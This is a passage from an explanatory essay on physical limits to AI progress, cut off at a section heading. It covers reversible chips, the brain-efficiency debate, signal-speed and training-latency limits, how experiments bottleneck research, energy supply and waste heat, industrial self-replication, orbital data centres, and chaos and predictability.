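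Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the chip company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that running a reversible chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast one on half the electricity. This suits AI, which already splits its work among many processors. But the extra chip can cost far more than the electricity it saves. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 chip cost 30,000 dollars in 2023 and uses about 3,000 dollars of electricity over five years. If a reversible chip had the same price and the same power use at full speed, running two at half speed would cost 30,000 dollars more in hardware and save 1,500 dollars of electricity. Reversible computing pays only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or if a data centre can't get more power at a reasonable price.

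The chips are at an early stage. About a dozen research programmes have built test chips that recycle energy in ordinary CMOS, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). Vaire, where Frank now works, tested one called Ice River in August 2025. It used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Its logic consisted of simple circuits such as adders. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had left these circuits unoptimized to concentrate on the resonator, the part that recycles the energy (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*).

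A 30 per cent saving is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) projects savings of 10 to 1,000 times, but for chips at cryogenic temperatures. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for AI hardware, rejects Vaire's approach because a resonator 34 micrometres across is too big for a dense chip. Vaire expects all computation to be reversible in 15 years, but *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, by the analyst Jon Peddie, still described the company's chips as proofs of concept in April 2026.

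### The brain-efficiency debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain's efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit. If so, computers that match the brain's efficiency could still improve about a millionfold, and AI might make those improvements quickly. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) disputed the figure, arguing that the brain is already within about one order of magnitude of what any conventional computer of its size could achieve. If he is right, hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left to improve, and a takeoff would have to be slower.

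Cannell estimates that a reliable bit needs up to one electronvolt of energy, more than fifty times Landauer's limit. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that each use this energy when a bit passes. The result is about 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, or 10 with low voltage and heavy error correction. Real chip wires use about that much. The brain runs on about ten watts. By this estimate, its wiring needs up to one watt, and its synapses, the junctions between neurons, need between a tenth of a watt and one watt.

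He also argues that a faster or smaller brain would overheat. A brain a tenth as wide using the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could cool only by radiating, and a brain that ran at a computer's clock speed would need ten megawatts.

The wiring estimate drew the most damaging reply, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* records. A commenter called spxtr took the published figures for a 100-metre coaxial cable. If one watt of signal goes in at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and the other 906 turn to heat. Information theory gives the greatest number of bits a second the cable could carry:

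$$B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{11}$$

Here $B$ is the bandwidth of 5 gigahertz, $S$ the received signal power and $N$ the thermal noise power. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times less than Cannell's lowest figure. The cable is too thick to fit on a chip, but it obeys the same physics as a thin wire, so the higher figure for chip wires must be due to engineering.

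Steven Byrnes, another participant, explained that the tile model fails because the voltage in a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost everywhere at once. The parts of the wire never hold separate bits, so passing a signal along doesn't erase any. Cannell had defended his model by noting that it predicts the capacitance of real wires. This explains why the model gives the right energy for ordinary wires at ordinary voltages, but it doesn't show that no wire could use less. The contest's organizer, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and judged the tile model probably invalid.

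*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the claimed energy per bit. A reliable memory needs a high energy barrier, but a well-designed machine can recover most of that energy, and only $kT \ln 2$ has to become heat. The post also objects to Cannell's estimate that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts when done as a synapse might do it, with thousands of charged particles. Digital logic could in principle do it with less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

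That qualification makes his claim much weaker, and it is no longer about thermodynamics. At Landauer's limit, a brain using 20 watts (a common estimate, twice Cannell's) could erase about 35 million bits a second at each of its roughly $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses. In Cannell's account, a typical synapse acts about once every two seconds. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) reports that Riedel, a physicist, considered it very unlikely that the brain comes close to the limit.

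The argument about temperature assumes that a computer can cool only through its surface. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that blood carries heat away from the brain and that pumped coolant does the same for chips. One calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres would remove about 400 megawatts as it warmed from freezing to boiling. That is forty times the heat Cannell's fast brain would give off.

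Even if Cannell were right about the energy of each operation, the brain might use far more operations than thinking requires. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so evolution could not have found a way to recognize images that needs a thousand steps in a row, even if it took fewer operations in total. Cannell replies that engineers developed deep learning separately and arrived at methods much like the brain's, and he takes this as evidence that both are close to the best available. He concedes that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative", but his conclusion depends on it most, because better algorithms could make AI far more capable on existing hardware.

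An AI could also use more power than a brain. One participant in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* saw little reason to settle the dispute about wires, because electricity would still be affordable for a machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power to match a person. A brain uses 20 watts, so the machine would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $17,500 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

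## Signal speed and experiments that cannot be hurried

Even a computer with cheap power and perfect cooling has to move signals between its parts. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). In one cycle of a 3 gigahertz processor, light travels 10 centimetres, so a signal from further away cannot arrive in time for the next cycle. The larger a computer is, the longer signals take to cross it.

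### Size against speed

Suppose that every part of a spherical computer of radius $R$ must be able to reach every other part within one step of the calculation, which lasts a time $t$. The longest path is $2R$, and a signal needs at least $2R/c$ to cross it, so

$$R \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

If a part has to send a request and wait for the answer, the largest radius is half that.

| Steps a second | Greatest width | Comparable to |
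|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 0.3 micrometres | A very small bacterium |
| $10^9$ | 30 centimetres | A large dinner plate |
| 1,000 | 300 kilometres | A small country |
| 25 | 12,000 kilometres | The Earth |

Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light is about three million times faster. An electronic system with signals travelling at the speed of light could therefore be about 450 kilometres wide and still send them from one side to the other as often as a brain does. A system the size of a brain could do so three million times as often.

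Light would take 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres between opposite points on the Earth's surface. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the trip takes about 100 milliseconds. Delays inside a human brain range from a few milliseconds to 100, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post by the researcher Anders Sandberg. A planet-wide AI that thought at roughly human speed could therefore be about as closely connected as a brain. If it thought a million times faster, it could do almost 19 hours of human thinking while a message crossed the planet at the speed of light.

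Sandberg studied such machines in *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999). One of his designs, Zeus, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of diamond-like material. Its processors and memory fill only the outermost 1.35 kilometres. Optical cables take up more than 99.9 per cent of the volume, although only one link in a hundred is long-range.

If each processor in a sphere of radius $R$ needs a fixed number of cables about as long as the sphere is wide, then $n$ processors need a volume of cable proportional to $nR$. The sphere's volume grows as $R^3$, so the number of processors can grow only as $R^2$. Doubling the sphere's width multiplies its volume by eight but the number of processors it can hold by only four.

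A slower computer can also be larger, because each part produces less heat. In Sandberg's later post, running a computer at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre about a thousandfold, much as in the reversible chips described above. A sphere that cools only through its surface could then grow from 470 metres in radius to 470 kilometres. With a billion times the volume, it would do about thirty million times as much computing in total, but each part would work more slowly and signals would take longer to cross the sphere.

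Sandberg proposes dealing with delay by dividing a large system into smaller ones that are synchronised internally and exchange results less often, as computers on the internet do. Light delay rules out a planet-sized mind whose parts all react to one another within a microsecond, but it doesn't limit how many fast AIs could run on the same planet and send each other messages. It also does little to constrain an AI in one building, because light crosses a 300-metre data centre in a microsecond, while a nerve signal takes about 1,500 times as long to cross a brain.

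### The delay wall in AI training

Training a large AI model is a single calculation spread over many thousands of chips, and parts of it have to happen in order. The model consists of layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training also runs in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted values. Extra chips can share the work within a step, but they can't start the next step until the current one is finished.

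Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run could get before these waits made it impossible. In their simplified model, a network has $L$ blocks, and each needs two multiplications of large tables of numbers on the way forward and two more on the way back, when the computer works out the adjustments. If each multiplication takes at least a time $t_L$, then training on $D$ tokens in batches of $b$ tokens takes at least

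$$t_{\text{train}} \ge 4 L\, t_L \,\frac{D}{b}$$

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a multiplication on Nvidia's A100 chip took at least 4.5 microseconds, however small it was. They allowed about the same time again for the network. With 100 blocks, a batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion batches fit in three months. At four million tokens a batch, the model can train on almost $9 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it can have about $4 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. Training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total is about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit beyond which more chips would not help at roughly $10^{31}$ FLOP.

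Efficiency would fall sooner, because at about $10^{28}$ FLOP, a hundred times the largest training run up to 2024, chips on ordinary networks would begin to spend much of their time waiting for data. The best links then available would raise that threshold to about $10^{30}$ FLOP.

The speed of light contributes only a small part of the delay. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in nine microseconds, much further than most signals in a data centre go. The rest of the delay comes from starting each calculation on the chip and passing data through network equipment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers might cut the delay from nine microseconds to 0.9, but probably no further with anything like present technology. Light travels only 270 metres in that time, so the size of the building would start to matter.

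The limit on a training run's size rises with the square of the batch size and the training time, and falls with the square of the delay. A tenfold shorter delay or tenfold bigger batches would allow a run a hundred times larger, and training for six months instead of three would allow one four times larger. But the returns from bigger batches diminish quickly past a certain size, because the extra text only refines an adjustment that is already accurate enough. Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers, though it isn't clear how far they can go before the models learn less from the same amount of computing.

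In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach $10^{28}$ FLOP, where they begin to lose efficiency, in about three years and the wall in about seven. Genewein and colleagues still estimate that the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, so the expected dates have hardly changed. Runs would begin to lose efficiency around 2028 and reach the wall in the early 2030s. Nvidia now connects 72 chips with the kind of fast link that used to connect eight, which delays the loss of efficiency more than it delays the wall.

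The wall also matters less if progress depends less on the size of a single run. If software keeps getting three times as efficient each year, a run of $10^{31}$ FLOP in 2032 will match a 2026 run with about 700 times as much compute. Developers can also run many copies of a model as a group, or let one model reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning is subject to the same delays, because a model produces its tokens one after another. With 100 blocks and nine microseconds per multiplication, each token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, which allows about 550 tokens a second, still more than a hundred times as fast as a person talks.

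### The pace of experiments

Many processes outside the computer run no faster when an AI thinks faster. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person could do some 2,700 years of human thinking between divisions, but the cells would not divide any sooner. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, and a coating that has to last for decades wears out at a rate set by chemistry.

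Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a calculation gains when only part of it gets faster, and it applies equally well to research. If a project spends a share $w$ of its time waiting on experiments, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If a ten-year project spends 30 per cent of its time, or three years, waiting on experiments, faster thinking can shorten only the other seven years. If AI does that work ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 years, a 2.7-fold gain. At a hundred times faster, it takes 3.07 years. Even with instant thinking it takes three years, so the gain cannot exceed about 3.3-fold.

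If a project spends a fraction $w$ of its time waiting, it can speed up by a factor of at most $1/w$. That is tenfold for a project that waits 10 per cent of the time and a hundredfold for one that waits 1 per cent. Mathematics involves almost no such waiting. AI software research runs most of its experiments on computers, where the waiting is for chips and training runs.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, puts physical work at about 40 per cent of researchers' time in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry. If AI did everything else, Anthropic's economic model predicts three to four times as much output from the same budget in these sciences, compared with 15 to 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics. Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup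 of 2.5 times when 40 per cent of the work cannot be accelerated, but it measures how much faster one project finishes, whereas Anthropic's model estimates how much research a budget can fund. With present AI, the model predicts 1.41 times as much output in chemistry and about twice as much in statistics. Nobody has yet observed gains of these sizes.

Experiments already seem to be falling behind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is enough time for about a fifth more work. Yet 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later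 stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. He cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent users of AI.

A growing backlog shows that ideas are arriving faster than scientists can test them, but it doesn't show why the tests are slow. Scientists might be waiting for a grant, a technician or a free microscope. More money can shorten those waits, but it can't make a mouse age faster. The survey is therefore better evidence that experiments slow research today than that they must always do so.

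In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their expectation is compatible with Amdahl's law, since even a threefold gain would be an enormous change in the pace of science.

### Ways to wait less

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, but AI could reduce it by running many experiments side by side. Testing a thousand compounds for a week each takes 19 years one at a time, but one week in a thousand separate dishes, if there are enough laboratories and robots. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that physical automated laboratories mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories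 can also be prohibitively expensive.

Running experiments in parallel helps less when each result determines what to try next. Suppose a project needs six rounds, and each result can come out in ten ways, each calling for a different follow-up. To finish in the time of one round, a laboratory would have to run every possible follow-up in advance, for a total of more than 100,000 experiments. Even that works only if the later experiments don't need anything the earlier ones produce, such as a new strain of mouse. The minimum time is the number of rounds that must happen in sequence multiplied by the length of a round, just as training time depends on the number of batches.

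Choosing experiments better can reduce the number of rounds. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare far more past results with competing hypotheses than any person could, and so design a more informative next experiment. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely hypotheses. A researcher who rules them out one at a time may need 999 experiments, while one who rules out half of the remaining hypotheses each time needs about ten. If each experiment gives a yes or a no, even a perfect reasoner can't reliably find the right hypothesis in fewer than ten. Whether experiments can divide the hypotheses this evenly depends on the subject.

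Researchers can also shorten some experiments. Many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 degrees of warming, so engineers heat a material by 40 degrees to see ten years of ageing in under eight months. But heat can set off reactions that would never happen at normal temperatures. Doctors sometimes measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives, but a drug that shrinks tumours doesn't always lengthen lives. Simulation can replace some experiments if a computer can solve the equations accurately enough.

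How much all this would save depends on what the AI is trying to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI. She expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. But it points out that people have done much less work on how hard the technologies themselves are to develop.

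It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long the work would take. Experiments would be a large part of the estimate. If each round took a month, Cotra's schedule would leave room for 12 to 24 rounds in sequence, which may be plenty for some technologies but far too few for others.

Such estimates have succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and may have missed many failed forecasts. Tsiolkovsky showed only that such a rocket was possible, which is easier than predicting when someone would build one.

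To address the common objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that only match top human experts. If these AIs could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, smarter ones might still manage it by finding a route that needs fewer experiments, though they would have to wait for those experiments to finish.

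## Energy supply and waste heat

Experiments and the computers that plan them use energy as well as time, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. An AI that kept growing would therefore need more and more power, and a way to get rid of the heat.

The market-research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, 31 per cent of it for servers built for AI. Averaged over the year, that share is about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is higher, at about 30 gigawatts, because it counts the power all AI chips sold would need at full load. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's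 total energy supply, including fuel for cars, heating and industry, at just over 600 exajoules, or an average of about 19,000 gigawatts.

| Source or use of energy | Watts | Slack above AI's present use |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers, 2026 | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | None |
| World electricity use | $3.3 \times 10^{12}$ | 2.2 orders of magnitude |
| All human energy use | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | 3 orders of magnitude |
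| Sunlight reaching Earth | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 6.9 orders of magnitude |
| The Sun's whole output | $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ | 16.3 orders of magnitude |

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Capturing the rest would take a vast swarm of collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere.

A limited electricity supply would constrain AI's abilities only if those abilities required a lot of power. In *But won’t we run out of data*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to worries about electricity by pointing out that a human body runs on about 100 watts. At that efficiency, the power that AI uses today would support 200 million human-level minds. This shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not how long engineers would need to build it.

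### How much heat the Earth can take

Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight and reflects the rest. Its temperature stays steady when it radiates as much heat into space as it absorbs. The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so the temperature rises only with the fourth root of the power. If people release extra heat $Q$ on a planet that absorbs power $P$, its temperature changes from $T$ to

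$$T\left(1 + \frac{Q}{P}\right)^{1/4}$$

An extra 1 per cent of heat raises Earth's temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent. That much heat would be $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ watts, about 63 times present human energy use. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, which gives a warming of 0.64 °C. Using the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin instead gives 0.72 °C. Feedbacks would add to the warming, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

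Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used this balance to ask how long a civilization could keep increasing its energy use before its planet became uninhabitable. They put the heat from human energy use today at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. They then considered several levels of warming at which life would be in trouble. Their formula gives the energy use that would cause each one:

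| Warming before feedbacks | Possible effect | Energy use compared with 2025 | Time to reach it at 1% growth a year | Time to reach it if energy use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | About half the warming people have already caused | 63 times | 420 years | 6 years |
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity | 540 times | 630 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | Much of the Earth too hot for people | 1,100 times | 710 years | 10 years |
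| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water | 4,600 times | 850 years | 12 years |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year. Cutting waste heat to a tenth through greater efficiency would delay this by only about 230 years at that growth rate, and by just over three years if energy use doubled annually. The main weakness is the assumption that growth continues for centuries, which they acknowledge may not hold. Their climate model is also very simple, though when they tested it on the heat expected from industrial regions in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, not far below the 0.44 to 0.54 °C from a detailed simulation.

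The amount of heat added to the planet also depends on the energy source. Coal, oil, gas and uranium hold energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, so using them adds heat. Fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of primary energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*. Wind turbines and dams capture energy from moving air and water that friction would have turned into heat anyway.

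Solar panels mostly redirect heat, but they also add some because they absorb light that the surface beneath them would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black panel replaces a surface that reflects 30 per cent of the light. If the panel converted all the light into electricity, it would add 0.3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. A panel that converts a quarter of the light adds 1.2 joules, which is less than half of the about three joules that a nuclear plant releases for each joule of electricity. Panels on dark ground add less. Satellites that collect sunlight and beam it down to Earth would add all of that energy as new heat.

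### Will heat be the main bottleneck?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, claim that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will limit AI more than data or money in the coming decades. They give no figure for how much heat the Earth can take. If the limit is the extra 1 per cent calculated above, AI's power use would have to grow 60,000-fold to reach it.

That could happen within decades if growth never slowed. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. At that rate, AI would reach the limit in 27 years. The IEA expects slower growth, with AI's electricity use tripling between 2025 and 2030. At that pace, AI would reach the limit in 50 years. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every ten months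 since mid-2024 (Epoch AI's *AI energy use*). If AI's total power use grew that fast, it would reach the limit in 13 years.

But energy supply would become a problem much earlier. If AI's electricity use grew by 50 per cent a year, it would match the world's current electricity use after about 13 years and its current total energy use after 17. The world's energy supply grew by just 1.7 per cent in 2025. Heat could become the main bottleneck only once people could expand the energy supply about thirty times as fast. More efficient chips would also let AI do far more computing before it reached any limit on heat.

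A warmer planet radiates more heat, so the Earth has no maximum rate of heat loss at anything like present temperatures, although Zhu and Zhu also argue that it is already near one. They make a stronger case that ecosystems could collapse abruptly, after less warming than a smooth estimate would suggest. Greenhouse gases currently contribute much more to that danger than waste heat does, and an AI industry that burns natural gas adds to them.

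They propose that AI development continue, with total heat kept near its present level and new computing offset by energy that AI saves elsewhere, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. That is nearly four times what it expects all data centres to use in 2030. It is less certain that total energy use would fall, because cheaper production encourages people to produce more.

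### How fast industry could copy itself

Human energy use would take about 540 years to equal the sunlight reaching Earth if it kept growing at 1.7 per cent a year, but only 13 years if it doubled every year. A forecast for the next few decades therefore depends much more on how quickly people or machines can build power plants, chip factories and robots than on the size of the final limit.

In *The industrial explosion*, a report for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate this speed for an economy in which AI can do all the thinking. At first AI would direct human workers, which they think might raise physical output about tenfold. Once robots could do the physical work, they could also build more robots and factories, so output could keep doubling without more people.

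Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doublings to take about a year with present physical technology. American factories produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests that they could copy themselves in two years, or in a year or less if AI managed them better. A second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. The simplest version of this estimate is five months, and adjustments in both directions bring it to about a year.

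The doublings would then get faster as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. They use animals to estimate the fastest possible pace. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. One reader objected that evolution may not have produced the fastest possible doubling time, so machines might double faster. But fruit flies don't have to make steel or computer chips, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that such simple animals may be a poor guide to machines that must reproduce a whole economy.

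They also estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run $10^{14}$ humanoid robots at 100 watts each. Balbi and Lingam's model suggests that generating that much electricity with black solar panels would heat the planet by about 2 °C if the panels were perfectly efficient, and by about 7 °C if they were 25 per cent efficient, before climate feedbacks.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates a similar starting speed from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If factories could also produce their workers, the economy could reinvest much more of its output. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, or closer to every two years if it used no fossil fuels. Growth starting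 from today's economy would be slower, because few of the necessary robots exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why energy limits the solar version. Suppose a power system takes a time $\tau$ to generate as much energy as its construction used. Even if all its output goes into building more of the same, it cannot double in less than

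$$\tau \ln 2$$

With present solar technology $\tau$ is about 1.6 years, so each doubling takes at least 1.1 years. But much of a solar panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. An economy that doubled every few months could use flimsy panels that lasted a year. Binder designed such a system, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, and estimated that it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once factories and supply-chain delays are included, the whole system could double in about 16 days.

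Nobody has built anything like this. It would need abundant robot labour and solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. Tin would become scarce at around $10^{15}$ watts, about fifty times present human energy use. Binder also concedes that robots and chips have longer supply chains, whose speed is harder to work out from basic physics. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that making the most advanced chips was plausibly the main bottleneck to doubling every year.

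Actual robot production gives mixed evidence. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months, while production of robotic arms, at 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years (Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*). The humanoid robots' growth started from a tiny base, so it is weak evidence about how fast a mature industry would grow. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilization for the Second World War, sudden demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. However, those factories relied on human workers, and the predictions of yearly doubling assume that human labor no longer limits production.

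Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI and robots could replace nearly all the labour that industry needs. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran out, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. If it hadn't, growth would stall well before waste heat became a serious problem.

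AI could also become more capable without more factories. Forethought treats better software and better chip designs as separate feedback loops from chip production, and neither depends on robots copying themselves.

### What holds AI back in 2026

The present obstacles are more ordinary. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, puts the delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines at two to six years. The IEA also reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Planning offices are struggling with the number of applications, and communities are opposing data centres as concern about electricity prices and the environment grows.

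No law of physics sets any of these delays, and companies already work around some of them. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the AI company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. But turbines are scarce, and the IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand.

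Using the grid differently could also help. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent. US AI data centres could need about 100 gigawatts by 2030 if present trends continue. The shutdowns might not be easy, because training runs need steady power, but the estimate shows how much the limit depends on how people operate the grid.

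### Computing in orbit

A data centre in orbit could collect sunlight without a grid connection, and its waste heat would go into space instead of warming the Earth. But it could shed that heat only by radiating it, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu therefore expect large orbital data centres to need radiators covering several square kilometres.

By the same fourth-power law, an ideal flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides together, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. At 77 °C it needs about 0.6, but the chips then have to run hotter. Real radiators would have to be larger, because they also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels would cover more area, about 2.9 square kilometres if they converted a quarter of the sunlight. Cooling is therefore a serious engineering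 problem, but it doesn't rule out computing in orbit.

Zhu and Zhu add that a launch releases heat on Earth, so a satellite must run long enough to make up for it. If a rocket burns 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it delivers, and each kilogram of satellite supports 50 watts of computing, the satellite would make up for its launch in about four months, not counting the energy used to manufacture it. Getting enough hardware into orbit would be harder. On the same assumptions, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes and need 200 flights by a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Matching the 20 gigawatts that AI uses on the ground today would take 4,000 flights.

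## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some forecasts fail no matter how much computing power the forecaster has. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. For example, two pinballs that start a hair's breadth apart soon hit different bumpers. No instrument measures a starting state perfectly, so any forecast of a chaotic system starts with a small error that grows over time, even if the forecaster knows the laws of motion exactly.

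### How errors grow

If a forecast starts with an error $\delta$, the error after a time $t$ is on average about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The number $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly the system amplifies errors. Suppose the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$. That happens at the predictability horizon:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

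Better instruments reduce $\delta$, but the prediction horizon grows only logarithmically as $\delta$ shrinks. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds $\ln(1000)/\lambda$ to the horizon, or about ten times the error's doubling time. If errors double every day, this extends the horizon by about ten days. A second thousandfold improvement may be far harder to achieve, and it would add only another ten days.

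Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. A ball rolls without friction between three round bumpers. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gap $L$ between any two is at least 5 centimetres. If the ball is off course by a small distance $d$, it strikes the curved bumper where the surface points in a slightly different direction, by an angle of at least $d/R$. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next bumper, it is off course by at least

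$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, reaches half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 centimetres after 12. By then the error is larger than the radius of a bumper, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of one might miss it completely.

| Precision of the launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
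|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| The size of an atom | 11.9 |
| $6 \times 10^{-18}$ metres | 22.2 |

Going from a tenth of a millimetre to the size of an atom is a millionfold improvement, and it buys fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating it more precisely than the width of an atom. That precision limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre a second, the principle allows a precision of about $6 \times 10^{-18}$ metres, far less than the width of a proton. Heat is a better reason to set the limit near the width of an atom, because at room temperature the ball's random jitter shifts it by about a tenth of that width on the way to the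 next bumper. But even without jitter, the number of predictable bounces would only rise from about 12 to about 22.

### From pinball to people

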